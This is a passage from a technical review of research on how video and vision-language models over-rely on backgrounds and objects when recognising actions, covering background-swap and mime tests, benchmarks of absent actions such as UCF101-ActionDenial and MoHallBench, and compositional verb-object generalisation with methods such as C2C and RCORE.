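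Across all the swapped clips in that 400-way test, CLIP's answer matched the person's action 4.3% of the time and the background's 15.1%. The other four-fifths of its answers matched neither. Some were probably near misses, since Kinetics has several similar classes, such as those for basketball. Others may reflect how odd a cut-out person looks in a scene with different lighting. Pasting each person into another clip of the same action would show how much the editing alone lowers accuracy, but Zhou and colleagues don't report that control. The comparison between the two percentages is more robust than either figure alone, because the editing affects both the person and the background, though not necessarily equally.

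### Removing the background, or asking the model to ignore it

Zhou and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias by changing the classifier. They trained versions of Slow-Only from scratch on 50 Kinetics classes. One version received only the cut-out person. A two-branch version processed the original video and the cut-out separately before combining them. They also trained some versions on extra clips with randomly chosen backgrounds.

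| Classifier | Normal clips | Swapped: person's action | Swapped: background's action | Mimed clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original video only | 49.9% | 9.6% | 23.4% | 6.9% |
| Cut-out person only | 23.5% | 23.3% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Two branches | 51.5% | 12.8% | 19.8% | 8.3% |
| Two branches, random backgrounds added | 43.0% | 23.2% | 8.6% | 10.9% |

Removing the background almost eliminated answers based on it, but also halved accuracy on normal clips. The two-branch version did slightly better than the original on every measure, although it still relied more on the background than on the person. Adding random backgrounds reversed this, but lowered accuracy on normal clips by 8.5 points.

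None of these changes helped much with mimes. The cut-out-only classifier recognised the actions of 23% of people taken from ordinary clips, but under 10% of mimed actions from the same 50 classes. The background can't explain that gap, because this classifier never received one. Mimed movements may differ from real ones, and the classifier may also be using clothing that mimes often don't wear, such as a swimsuit or a helmet.

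Retraining a language model is expensive, so Zhou and colleagues changed the prompt instead. They gave GPT-4o mini the five-option test with a neutral prompt, then with one telling it to consider only the person and ignore the surroundings. Background answers fell from 51.4% to 47.0%, and correct answers rose from 39.1% to 40.9%. They also had GPT-4.1 write 20 prompts one at a time, giving it the scores after each. With the best of these, background answers fell to 41.6% and correct answers rose to 46.7%.

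Small differences in wording mattered a lot. GPT-4o mini got 45.3% right when the prompt began "Ignore the background", but 40.2% when it asked what the person was doing "regardless of the background". When told to look only at the background, the model gave background answers just 1.6 points more often and still named the person's action 35.8% of the time. It evidently couldn't separate the person's action from the background on request. Prompting changes how much the model relies on each, but there is little sign that it makes the model better at recognising movement.

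### Answering from a list of objects

In *Unbiasing through Textual Descriptions*, Shvetsova, Nagrani and colleagues (2025) replaced videos with text. They took eight frames from each clip and had a vision-language model describe each one. A language model then reduced each description to a list of visible objects, such as "person, makeup brush, makeup sponge, makeup palette". A third model, which received only text, turned the lists and the class names into embeddings and chose the class with the highest cosine similarity.

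Their measure of a dataset's bias is the best accuracy that any model can reach from one kind of information. If *D* is a dataset of *N* videos, φ is the information available (such as object lists), and γ is a model that uses only φ, the bias is:

M(D, φ) = max over γ of (1/N) × Σ M(vₙ, γ)

Here, M(vₙ, γ) is 1 if the model classifies video *n* correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Nobody can test every possible model, so a measured value is a minimum, and a model that uses object lists better might score higher.

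| Information | UCF101 | Kinetics-400 | Something-Something V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 63.3% | 45.9% | 5.3% |
| Verbs, with objects removed | 50.8% | 24.8% | 5.8% |
| Full descriptions | 66.3% | 48.0% | 6.4% |
| Objects, with a classifier trained on the dataset | 80.3% | 60.7% | 13.6% |

Only the first three rows are relevant to zero-shot recognition, because they involve no training on the dataset. An object list is enough to classify 63% of UCF101 clips correctly, and adding activities and spatial layout gained only three points. The smaller CLIP model in the earlier comparison of 2026 systems scored 74.9% on UCF101 from the images themselves.

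Movement may still be informative despite the low scores for verbs, because many Kinetics classes share a verb. The word "playing" can't separate "playing piano" from "playing guitar". Something-Something V2 instead uses label templates that leave the object blank, such as "tearing [something] into two pieces", so object lists are nearly useless for identifying its actions.

Training a classifier on the lists raised the UCF101 score by 17 points. Shvetsova and colleagues attribute such gains to chance regularities in a dataset. A piano is an obvious clue to "playing piano", but a mirror or a bouquet of flowers helps predict "apply makeup" only because they happen to appear in many of the clips. A zero-shot model hasn't trained on the benchmark, so it can't learn the second kind of clue from it, although its web data may contain similar regularities.

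Shvetsova and colleagues identified the most predictable clips by training nine classifiers on the object lists and marking each clip that all nine classified correctly. These made up 73% of UCF101's test clips, 55% of Kinetics-400's and 7% of Something-Something V2's. They then removed the marked clips and retested existing video models on the rest. On Kinetics-400, one model's accuracy fell from 61.4% to 36.9% and another's from 85.0% to 71.9%.

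Some of that fall has nothing to do with objects. Clips that are easy to classify from a list may also be clear, well lit and typical, so removing them makes the test harder in other ways. Removing them also changes the mix of classes. When Shvetsova and colleagues removed the same number of clips but kept the original class proportions, the second model scored 75.5%, a loss of 9.5 points instead of 13.1.

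The method identifies clips that a model could classify from objects, but it doesn't show whether a model does so. One trained model scored 99.0% on all of UCF101 and 98.1% on the clips that remained after the removal, so it must be using something the lists don't capture, which could be movement, posture or finer visual detail.

With full descriptions, the middle frame alone yields 61.3% on UCF101 and 39.7% on Kinetics-400, compared with 66.3% and 48.0% for all eight frames. The best single frame seems to do as well as all eight, but the researchers need the correct answer to choose it. Even eight descriptions of separate stills record little of how a person moves, so the comparison can't show how much movement would have added. The object lists are fairly reliable. Seven people checked 761 listed objects against the frames and could see 87.6% of them.

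### Covering the background in zero-shot recognition

In *Can masking background and object reduce static bias for zero-shot action recognition?*, Fukuzawa, Hara and colleagues (2025) applied the masking approach to zero-shot models. They tested two video versions of CLIP, ViFi-CLIP and ActionCLIP, on whole clips, on clips with a box over the person, and on clips with everything except the person painted a single colour. They also trained some versions with backgrounds masked in a different random colour for each video.

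The table gives ViFi-CLIP's accuracy on unseen classes. For the 200-class test, it trained on 16 clips from each of the other 200 Kinetics-400 classes. For the 50-class tests, it trained on the 350 classes that don't appear in Mimetics.

| Test | Training clips with masked backgrounds | Whole clip | Person covered | Only the person visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics, 200 classes | none | 51.6% | 38.6% | 6.9% |
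| Kinetics, 200 classes | two-thirds | 50.6% | 37.9% | 14.1% |
| Kinetics, 50 classes | none | 74.4% | 61.6% | 19.3% |
| Kinetics, 50 classes | two-thirds | 72.4% | 61.2% | 42.5% |
| Mimetics, 50 classes | none | 16.7% | 6.8% | 11.5% |
| Mimetics, 50 classes | two-thirds | 19.3% | 6.6% | 16.5% |

Without masked training, ViFi-CLIP kept three-quarters of its accuracy on the 200 unseen classes when a box hid the person, but less than a seventh when only the person was visible. This is the clearest evidence that scores on unseen Kinetics classes come largely from the setting.

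The low person-only scores must have come largely from the unfamiliar look of a figure on a coloured field. After training on masked clips, the model recognised the action in more than twice as many person-only clips in the 50-class Kinetics test, although it still had no training examples of those actions. A test that edits the video only at evaluation time can therefore make a model seem worse at recognising people's actions than it is.

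Fukuzawa and colleagues found that masked training greatly improved recognition from the person alone but barely changed accuracy with the person covered, which went from 61.6% to 61.2%. The model had learned to use the person and could still use the background, which supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that masking prevents models from depending too much on the background. The 2.6-point improvement on mimes amounts to fewer than 20 clips, and they report the best result from any stage of training, so it could easily be chance.

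In a test on Something-Something V2, painting the objects one colour and the background another hid what each object was but kept its outline and position. ActionCLIP's accuracy on unseen classes rose from 5.8% to 8.1%, while ViFi-CLIP's fell from 9.6% to 9.1%. Because both models' accuracy was so low and changed in opposite directions, the experiment provides little evidence about how to correct object bias in general.

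Isolating the person still leaves clothing and posture visible along with movement. Psychologists use point-light displays, which show only dots at the joints, partly for this reason. ViFi-CLIP also averages its features over the frames, which discards their order, so it couldn't use the sequence of a movement even with a perfect mask.

### Is it a mistake to use the setting?

Researchers disagree about whether relying on context is a flaw in a model. Fukuzawa and colleagues argue that a usable system should label dancing on a basketball court as dancing. Weinzaepfel and Rogez accept that context is useful but say that a system meant to match people should also understand a mime. On this view, "golf swing" names a movement, and a model that chooses that label because of the grass is right for the wrong reason. Relying on context causes problems in unusual situations, which are often the ones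 that matter. For example, a monitoring system in a care home needs to detect that someone in the kitchen has collapsed, even though most people in kitchens are cooking.

The other view is that context is evidence, and that ignoring it makes a model worse. Shvetsova and colleagues write that a strong bias towards one kind of information isn't necessarily bad, and that a good representation of a video would include its objects as well as its actions. Zhou and colleagues' cut-out-only classifier shows that a model can do worse without the setting. Objects also partly define some actions. Reger, Vrabie and colleagues (2025), in *Actions at a glance*, note that objects probably matter more for recognising tool use than for recognising a wave or a handshake.

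People also use context to recognise actions. *How are woodworking and baking represented as we walk from the workshop* (Kroczek, Roidl and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments by Wurm and Schubotz in which a mismatched scene interfered with recognising an action and a matching scene helped when the action was hard to make out. In the 2026 study, 24 people sat in a virtual kitchen, workshop or empty room and sorted photographs of kitchen and workshop actions by similarity. The room affected how closely people agreed about the kitchen actions, but not the workshop actions.

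Probability theory helps to separate sensible use of context from overuse. Suppose that someone on a golf course is either swinging a club or sweeping leaves, and that the scene alone makes the odds 19 to 1 in favour of golf. If the movement and the scene are independent pieces of evidence once the action is fixed, an ideal observer multiplies:

odds of sweeping = odds from the scene × strength of the movement evidence

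If the visible movement is 100 times likelier for sweeping than for a golf swing, the odds of sweeping become 100 to 19, or an 84% chance. If the clip is blurred and the movement is only twice as likely for sweeping, the odds are 2 to 19, and "golf swing" remains the better answer. The observer uses the scene in both cases, and goes wrong only by letting it outweigh movement that is clear enough to identify the action.

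This suggests testing a model on the person without a background, then on the same person in a misleading scene. If it fails both times, it couldn't recognise the action even without the background, so relying on the scene is reasonable. If it fails only in the misleading scene, the scene has overridden evidence the model could use.

Aglinskas and Anzellotti ran part of this comparison on 28 people and several networks. Everyone chose from five labels, so guessing would get 20%.

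| | Whole clip | Only the body | Only the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4% | 93.9% | 76.3% |
| Standard network | 52.5% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Network with separate body and background streams | 66.3% | 62.5% | 42.5% |

People can learn a lot about an action from the background, but they hardly need it. The standard network did no better than guessing without the background. Some of that difference comes from the experiment's design, since the standard network had never trained on bodies against a black background, while the two-stream network had. People also watched the body clips after the background clips, so practice may have helped them. But the two-stream network reached 62.5%, so a fairly simple model can learn to recognise many of these actions from the body.

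In *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can recognize actions performed without the usual objects. They recorded two actors miming actions such as a basketball shot, transferred the 86 performances to an animated character, and placed the character on a blank, matching or misleading background. The models and 60 people chose from four labels. GPT-4o mini appears twice because Cho and colleagues also tested it after showing it three solved examples.

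| | Blank | Matching | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.6% | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.3% | 68.6% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.9% | 66.3% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, with examples | 74.4% | 94.2% | 52.3% |

The last row is the most informative. Given examples, GPT-4o mini recognised about three-quarters of the mimes on a blank background, so it could often interpret the movement. A misleading background lowered its accuracy by 22 points, while people's accuracy fell by less than half a point. At least for this model, the scene overrode usable evidence. When Gemini had to answer in its own words, it described someone miming a climb in front of a concert hall as conducting an orchestra.

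Cho and colleagues kept only performances that at least two of three researchers had labelled the same way, which made high human scores likely. Animation may put models at a disadvantage, but it would do so on all three backgrounds, so it can't explain the differences between them. The models date from 2024 and are well behind current ones, though there is some sign that newer models have the same problem. *MoHallBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the newer Qwen3-VL reported actions that never happened more often when the scene or object made them likely.

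InternVL3, the largest model in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, chose the background's action in nearly half of the swapped clips. They didn't test it on the cut-out people alone, so these errors could mean either that it relies too much on the scene or that it can't recognize the person's action.

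## Does the model check that the action happens?

Every UCF101 clip labelled "playing piano" shows someone playing a piano. A model that gives this label whenever it detects a person and a piano would get all of these clips right. It would fail only on clips of people who sit at a piano and chat, or dust the keys, and standard test sets contain almost none. Swapping the backgrounds doesn't add such clips, because the person in an edited clip is still performing one of the listed actions.

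In *Learning to Deny*, Abdullah, Azad and Rawat (2026) use "action denial" to mean the ability to tell that an action isn't happening when the people, objects and setting suggest that it is. They built a benchmark for it, UCF101-ActionDenial.

### Clips without the action

For each of UCF101's 101 actions, annotators searched YouTube for videos that show the action's usual context but not the action. Some of the clips are "context only", such as a person near a piano who isn't playing it. Others are "same context, different motion", in which people do something else that suits the setting. For example, the clips for "not basketball dunk" show players dribbling, passing and shooting without dunking.

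The annotators checked every clip by hand and discarded about a fifth of the candidates. The finished benchmark has 11,283 clips. The training set has 7,059 clips, none of which show the action. The test set has 3,549 clips without the action and 675 with it.

The standard for an action is strict. Moving a golf club slightly doesn't count as a golf swing. Some captions also include the result of the action. The caption for "field hockey penalty" describes someone taking the shot and scoring, so it wouldn't fit a penalty that the goalkeeper saves. On clips like that, a model could recognise the movement and still fail by overlooking the outcome.

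The model chooses among 11 options for each clip, so random guessing would be correct about 9% of the time. If the action is absent from the clip, the main distractor describes it anyway, nine other options describe unrelated actions, and the correct option is "None of the choices accurately describes this video." If the action is present, the wrong options include similar actions, such as playing a sitar when the person is playing a guitar.

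Most of the 20 models scored above 90% when the action was present and between 20% and 35% when it was absent. VideoLLaMA3-7B had the highest score when the action was absent, at 51.5%. Most models did slightly worse on context-only clips than on clips with a different motion, perhaps because seeing another motion helps them rule out the caption. Abdullah and colleagues asked 36 people to judge whether the action was absent, and the participants were right 86.6% of the time.

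The table shows six of the models, along with three variations on the test. All columns after the first use clips without the action.

| | Action present | Action absent | Explicit denial option | Main distractor removed | Yes/no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 96.0% | 51.5% | 51.9% | 98.4% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 97.6% | 45.7% | 57.6% | 98.9% | 67.1% |
| Ovis2.5-9B | 97.5% | 34.1% | 74.7% | 93.9% | 61.1% |
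| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.4% | 25.1% | 57.7% | 94.9% | 61.3% |
| Oryx-7B | 85.6% | 22.1% | 58.3% | 83.2% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 21.5% | 46.7% | 93.8% | 64.9% |
| People | – | – | – | – | 86.6% |

### How much depends on the question?

When Abdullah and colleagues replaced the main distractor with another unrelated action, nearly every model chose "None" for at least 83% of the clips. The models can therefore use the "None" option, but they fail to choose it when a caption matches the scene. But this result doesn't show that they can rule out the action in the original distractor, because no remaining option mentions it.

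Two other results suggest that most errors come from plausible wrong answers. Abdullah and colleagues replaced the correct caption with "None" on ordinary UCF101 clips, and Ovis2.5-9B chose it 78.7% of the time, even though the other options were similar actions. On Something-Something V2, which includes failed and pretended versions of some actions, it did so only 16.0% of the time. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with Qwen3-VL-8B in MoHallBench, their benchmark of actions that models wrongly report. The model was right 40.9% of the time when asked about an absent action closely related to the real one, as the Heimlich manoeuvre is to CPR, and 83.7% of the time when the absent action was more distantly related.

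The wording of the main test also encourages models to choose an action. The prompt begins by stating that the video shows people performing an action, then asks for the caption that "most accurately" describes it. "Playing a piano" describes someone sitting silently at a piano better than any of the nine unrelated captions do. The number of options matters much less. With four options, Ovis2.5-9B rose slightly to 36.4%, and VideoLLaMA3-7B fell to 43.7%.

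In the explicit denial test, a longer statement replaces "None". For example, it may say that the scene may contain cues for playing a piano, but the person isn't playing one. Ovis2.5-9B's accuracy more than doubled, to 74.7%. But a model could choose this statement because it stands out as the only option that discusses the main distractor, and it's correct for every clip in the test.

The yes/no question is the fairest comparison with people, who also judged one action at a time. Across all the models, including one tested both with and without its reasoning mode, average accuracy was 26% with 11 options and 59% with yes/no questions. This shrinks the gap between models and people from about 60 points to 27. The ranking also changes a lot. VideoLLaMA3-7B scores highest with 11 options but lowest on the yes/no question.

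However, "no" was the right answer for every one of these clips, so a model that always said no would have scored 100%. Abdullah and colleagues don't report how often the models, or the people, said no when the action did happen. With 11 options, it is harder to score high on both present and absent actions, because a model that always chose "None" would get every clip in the first column wrong.

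In an experiment with still images, a model's ability to catch false assumptions depended on how it was asked. *Grounding the Ungroundable* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B rejected only 68 of 150 false assumptions when answering questions that contained them, but 138 when asked only whether each assumption was true. On another benchmark, however, a similar check wrongly rejected the assumption behind 13% of valid questions.

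### A habit of saying yes, or a false report?

Language models often agree with what a question suggests. Abdullah and colleagues therefore tested whether a model that wrongly answers yes about a clip also tends to fail to choose "None" from 11 options for the same clip. The correlation between the two errors, averaged across models, was 0.388, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the errors always occur together.

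Suppose a model fails to choose "None" for 70 out of 100 clips and wrongly says yes for 40. If the errors were unrelated, it would make both errors on about 28 clips. With a correlation of 0.40, it would make both on 37, so the link is moderate. A single underlying bias could explain it, but so could clips in which the hands are hard to see or the label is doubtful.

MoHallBench separates the two explanations more directly with opposite questions. One asks whether the video shows an action, and the other asks whether it shows no one doing it. If the action is absent, a model that always answers yes gets the first question wrong and the second right, for a score of 50%. A score well below 50% means the model reports the action however the question is worded.

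Chen and colleagues used this method on videos of dives that they cut off before the diver reached the water. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B about the entry into the water:

| Point in the dive where the clip ends | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 80.4% |
| 20% | 54.2% |
| 30% | 27.6% |
| 40% | 13.5% |
| 50% | 5.9% |
| 70% | 0.5% |

From 30% onwards, a tendency to answer yes can't explain the scores. The model reports that the diver enters the water, although the clip doesn't show it, apparently because it correctly predicts that a diver in mid-air is about to do so.

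Asking about the ending may prompt some of these errors. When Chen and colleagues asked models to freely describe clips of 11 kinds of action, cut off in this way, Qwen3-VL-8B added a missing ending 57% of the time. Tarsier2 did so only 5.7% of the time, but it answered both opposite questions correctly in 29.1% of cases.

The actions that models wrongly report aren't always the ones most closely tied to the scene. Chen and colleagues measured the tie between an object *o* and a verb *v* with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

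PMI(o, v) = log [P(v | o) / P(v)]

P(v | o) is the verb's share of all interactions with that object, and P(v) is its share of all interactions. If "open" made up 60% of interactions with doors but 10% of all interactions, the ratio would be 6. For a verb like "hold", which people do with almost everything, the ratio might be close to 1. Among actions that were common with an object, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly denied 67.3% of those with high PMI and 30.3% of those with low PMI. Chen and colleagues suggest that generic actions, such as picking something up, fit so many scenes that the model reports them without clear visual evidence.

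A model's tendency to agree with the user is a separate problem. The yes/no question in *Learning to Deny* doesn't reveal what the user believes. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (T V, Khosla and colleagues, 2026), a self-described video expert instead makes a false claim and asks whether it is true. Some of the claims swap one action for a similar one, such as mincing for slicing.

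Results from two pairs of Qwen models suggest that training a model to follow instructions makes it more likely to accept false claims. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL rejected 37.8% of false claims before this training and 29.1% after it. The 2-billion-parameter version fell from 32.4% to 25.7%. This test also used only false claims, so it can't distinguish a model that uses the video well from one that rejects every claim.

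### Reasoning and causal prompts

It would be natural to expect a model that reasons step by step to notice that nobody is playing the piano. In the 11-option test, three of the four reasoning models with a standard counterpart did worse than that counterpart. Abdullah and colleagues report that the reasoning often dwells on the context and leads to a confident choice of the most plausible action. The yes/no results give a different picture:

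| Standard model → reasoning model | 11 options | Yes/no question |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-9B → same model in reasoning mode | 34.1% → 40.4% | 61.1% → 60.6% |
| Kimi-VL → Kimi-VL-Thinking | 29.6% → 20.9% | 68.1% → 57.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B → Video-R1 | 25.1% → 14.6% | 61.3% → 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B → Lumian-VLR | 25.1% → 10.3% | 61.3% → 73.6% |

When the question was simple, Video-R1 and Lumian-VLR answered more often than Qwen2.5-VL that the action did not happen. Lumian-VLR also scored only 55.3% on clips that showed the action, so its poor result with 11 options may partly reflect general difficulty with that format.

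Telling a model what to reason about can help it recognize when no answer is correct. *When No Answer Is Correct* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) removed the correct answer from general questions about videos and added "None of the above". Qwen3-VL-8B chose that option 17.4% of the time, and 48.2% of the time when the prompt told it to check each option against the video. Giving models more frames improved their accuracy on the original questions but made them less likely to choose "None of the above".

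CausalAct, the remedy that Abdullah and colleagues propose, also tells the model what to check. It describes an action as the end of a chain:

person and object → interaction → motion → action

The prompt defines each part, works through one example with the action and one without it, and tells the model to look for the interaction and motion before choosing a caption. The full graph also includes the location and the spatial arrangement, but neither has an arrow leading to the action. This design is meant to stop the model from inferring that someone is playing the piano just because a piano is present. It doesn't suit some classes, such as "cliff diving", where the place is part of the action's meaning.

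With this prompt, Ovis2.5-9B did about as well on absent actions as it did in reasoning mode, and took 109 minutes of computing time instead of 639. VideoLLaMA3 often failed to follow the instructions and sometimes did worse. The improvement may not come from the graph itself, because removing parts of it or shuffling its arrows made little difference to untrained models. The prompt also mentions more than once that there may be no interaction or relevant action, which could make models more likely to choose "None".

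Abdullah and colleagues then trained three small models on questions about the graph. Some questions were abstract, such as how many arrows the graph has. Others used the training clips, such as which part of a description didn't belong. None of the questions named the target action. Accuracy on absent actions rose from 27.0% to 52.3% for Ovis2.5-2B, from 19.8% to 40.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and from 25.4% to 43.3% for VideoLLaMA3-2B.

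After this training, shuffling the graph lowered accuracy in most cases. Keeping the vision encoder fixed also lowered it, by roughly 15% on average. The models had apparently learned more than a new style of prompt. But Abdullah and colleagues report the gains only for clips without the action, and "None" was also the right answer in all their tests on other datasets. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the models choosing "None" more often. Scores on the 675 clips that do show the action would show whether the trained models now wrongly choose "None" for those too.

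### Larger and newer models

Nearly all the models in the UCF101-ActionDenial test are small and open, and several are now well out of date. Size helps, with Qwen2.5-VL scoring 19.8% on absent actions with 3 billion parameters, 25.1% with 7 billion and 45.7% with 72 billion. But size alone isn't enough in the test with the false expert, where the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B rejected only 39.8% of the false claims about similar actions, compared with 77.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 80.0% for people. Gemini's near-human result is harder to interpret because T V and colleagues used the same model to write the claims.

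A stricter test requires a model to accept a true statement about a video and reject a nearly identical false one, so a model that always said yes or always said no would score zero. Chen, Mahmood and Dras (2026) wrote 2,000 such pairs about objects, numbers, actions and other details for *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?*

| Model | True statements accepted | False statements rejected | Both correct |
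|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 84.6% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 95.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5 | 83.6% | 92.8% | 79.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 55.9% | 94.9% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 98.1% | 48.0% | 46.8% |

Not all newer models tend to say yes. GPT-5 and Gemma 4 err more often by rejecting true statements than by accepting false ones, while Qwen3-Omni accepts about half of the false statements. Actions remain harder than the test as a whole. Gemini 3 Flash got both statements right for only 55.8% of the action pairs in the captioning part of the test. But it received one frame per second, so it may have missed some brief movements.

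Models released since then are better at following movement. *VideoACE* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon correctly answers 86.7% of questions about interactions and 84.1% about the order of events in a single pass. But a model can put events in the right order and still add one that never happened. T V and colleagues tested for this by cutting a meaningful action out of a video and presenting the rest as complete. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct sequence from four options 70% of the time, compared with 82% for people. When it summarised the video in its own words, it kept to what the video showed only 38% of the time, compared with 78% for people.

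## Can a model recognise a familiar verb with a new object?

Someone who has seen people open drawers and close doors can recognise a person closing a drawer, even if they have never seen it done. This ability to recognise new combinations of familiar parts is called compositional generalisation. A model that answers "opening" whenever it detects a drawer would do well on training clips that mostly show people opening drawers, but it would fail on a clip of someone closing one.

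*C2C* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of this for video models. Each class is a verb-object pair, and every verb and object in the test also appears in training, but some of the pairs don't. Models must identify both the verb and the object, whereas an earlier benchmark, Something-Else, also showed familiar verbs with new objects but required only the verb.

A classifier with one output for each verb-object pair in its training data has no output for a new pair, so its accuracy on new pairs is zero by construction, as *Reachability Is Not Generalization* (2026) points out in a study of videos of people assembling things. Scoring verbs and objects separately makes the correct pair a possible output, but the model may still predict a wrong one.

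### Two video benchmarks

Li and colleagues built Sth-com from Something-Something V2. In *Why Can't I Open My Drawer?*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) added EK100-com, made from EPIC-KITCHENS-100, a collection of first-person kitchen videos.

| | Sth-com | EK100-com |
|---|---|---|
| Clips | 79,465 | 71,238 |
| Verbs | 161 | 81 |
| Objects | 248 | 216 |
| Pairs that occur | 5,124 | 1,320 |
| Share of all possible pairs | 12.8% | 7.5% |
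| New pairs in the test set | 956 | 187 |

Both test sets also contain pairs from training. Sth-com is the cleaner test because its validation and test sets contain different new pairs, while EK100-com uses the same 187 new pairs in both. Ahn and colleagues chose their models by validation accuracy, so clips of those 187 pairs influenced the choice, though not the training. As in other zero-shot tests, the "new" pairs may also have appeared in the networks' pretraining data.

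### Guessing the verb from the object

Ahn and colleagues first showed how a model can learn to guess the verb from the object. They chose four movements (up, down, left to right, right to left) and four objects (book, remote, glass, bottle), then trained CLIP on only four pairs, so that each object always appeared with the same movement. On the other 12 pairs, CLIP still recognised the objects well, but its verb accuracy fell below the 25% expected from random guessing. Guessing from the object does worse than chance because the verb paired with that object in training is always wrong for a new pair. A network without pretraining failed in the same way, so CLIP's web data can't be the only cause.

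Real training data is less extreme, so Ahn and colleagues defined two measures of how much a model favours familiar pairs. Both consider only the model's errors on clips of new pairs. False seen prediction is the share of these errors in which the model answers with a pair from training. False co-occurrence prediction is the share in which it answers with a frequent pair, defined as one whose number of training clips is more than one standard deviation above the mean.

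They applied these measures to C2C, Li and colleagues' model. C2C scores each pair twice, once by starting from the verb and judging which objects fit, and once by starting from the object, and combines the scores. When C2C used CLIP as its visual network, its false seen predictions on Sth-com rose from 53% to 63% of errors during training, and its false co-occurrence predictions rose from 26% to 29%. Training pairs are only 8.6% of the possible answers, but many of the other pairs make little sense, so even an unbiased model would probably choose training pairs more than 8.6% of the time.

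A third measure, the compositional gap, compares accuracy on whole pairs with what would be expected if verb and object errors were independent:

gap = pair accuracy − (verb accuracy × object accuracy)

On new verb-object pairs in Sth-com, C2C gets 54.36% of verbs and 56.10% of objects right. If its verb and object errors were independent, it would get both right 30.50% of the time. Its actual pair accuracy is 30.08%, which is 0.42 points lower. On familiar pairs, its accuracy is 3.24 points higher than it would be if the errors were independent.

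### The drawer

Ahn and colleagues also list the new pairs that C2C gets wrong most often, and "closing drawer" is tenth for Sth-com. The model misclassified 60 of about 87 "closing drawer" clips (69.0%). It labelled 31 of them "opening drawer", a pair from training, which accounts for 52% of the errors and 36% of all the clips. "Opening" is the most common verb for drawers in the training set, where it appears in 36.8% of drawer clips.

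Frequency may not be the whole explanation. Opening and closing a drawer involve the same hand and handle, and many of the frames look alike, so a model that ignores their order would confuse the two anyway. On EK100-com, C2C makes similar errors in both directions. When "put knife" was the new combination, 81 of the 340 errors were "take knife", and when "take plate" was new, 70 of the 259 errors were "put plate". C2C therefore doesn't simply prefer one of the two verbs, though a model that chose between them at random would also make both kinds of error.

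The verb accuracies are better evidence that familiarity matters. With CLIP, C2C gets 65.5% of verbs right on familiar verb-object pairs in EK100-com but only 49.6% on new ones, whereas a model that chose at random would do equally badly on both.

Object accuracy also falls on new pairs, which can't be explained by the model guessing the verb from the object. On Sth-com, C2C's object accuracy falls by 11.6 points, more than the 9.2-point fall for verbs. The model may also be guessing the object from the verb, or the new pairs may be harder to see. On EK100-com, verb accuracy falls more, by 16.0 points compared with 9.6 for objects.

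Some of the answers scored as errors are reasonable. C2C often answers "squeezing bag" for "squeezing plastic bag". It missed all 143 clips of "wash sink", and in 68 of them it answered "wash top". Ahn and colleagues left the pair "covering something with something" and "paper" out of their Sth-com list because its label was misleading. Nearly all the clips that the model labelled "pencil" showed someone covering a pencil with paper.

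### How RCORE works

RCORE, the remedy that Ahn and colleagues propose, changes how the model trains in two ways. The first, co-occurrence prior regularisation, creates artificial examples of new pairs:

1. It finds the moving region in a clip, such as one of someone closing a box, and blends in a still frame from another clip, such as one of a drawer.
2. It gives the result a mixed label. If the drawer frame has a weight of 0.3, the label is 70% "closing box" and 30% "closing drawer".
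3. It adds "closing drawer" to the possible answers for that batch of training clips. Ordinary training includes only the pairs in the training set, so it never directly raises the score of a new one.
4. It penalises the model if certain frequent pairs, which share a verb or an object with the example, score too close to the new pair.

The penalty for each frequent pair is

max(0, score of frequent pair − score of new pair + 0.5)

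If "closing door" scores 2.0 and "closing drawer" scores 1.8 (invented figures), the penalty is 0.7. The penalty is zero once "closing drawer" scores at least 0.5 higher than "closing door".

The artificial clips make "unseen" a little less strict, because they can include verb-object pairs from the test. The model still gets no real clips of those pairs, and the procedure creates clips without using the list of test pairs.

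The second part, temporal order regularisation, reverses the order of each clip's frame features and trains the model to represent the forward and reversed versions differently. It also shuffles the features and trains the model to predict the verb with low confidence from the shuffled version. In C2C, the forward and reversed versions had a cosine similarity of 0.92. RCORE reduced this to −0.79, though that only shows that the training did what it was designed to do. The training also separates the two versions for every verb, including ones like "shake" that look much the same backwards.

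Accuracy is a better test of whether RCORE helps. The table gives the percentage of clips where each model got both the verb and the object right. The first row shows a version of CLIP that scores verbs and objects separately. InternVideo2 is a network pretrained on video.

| Model | Sth-com, familiar pairs | Sth-com, new pairs | EK100-com, familiar pairs | EK100-com, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
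| CLIP, separate scores | 40.2 | 18.5 | 38.6 | 15.0 |
| CLIP with C2C | 46.3 | 30.1 | 42.7 | 21.6 |
| CLIP with RCORE | 45.0 | 33.9 | 39.7 | 28.4 |
| InternVideo2 with C2C | 51.5 | 39.5 | 47.3 | 30.3 |
| InternVideo2 with RCORE | 50.2 | 44.0 | 41.0 | 37.3 |

Scoring verbs and objects separately doesn't prevent the shortcut, because the part of the model that scores verbs can still use the object's appearance. RCORE did best on new pairs in every comparison. It improved verb accuracy on new pairs in Sth-com from 54.4% to 59.0% with CLIP and from 63.3% to 66.7% with InternVideo2. In a separate test on the validation set, the temporal part alone raised accuracy on new pairs by 3.8 points. The artificial examples alone raised it by 3.1 points but lowered accuracy on familiar pairs by 4.2 points.

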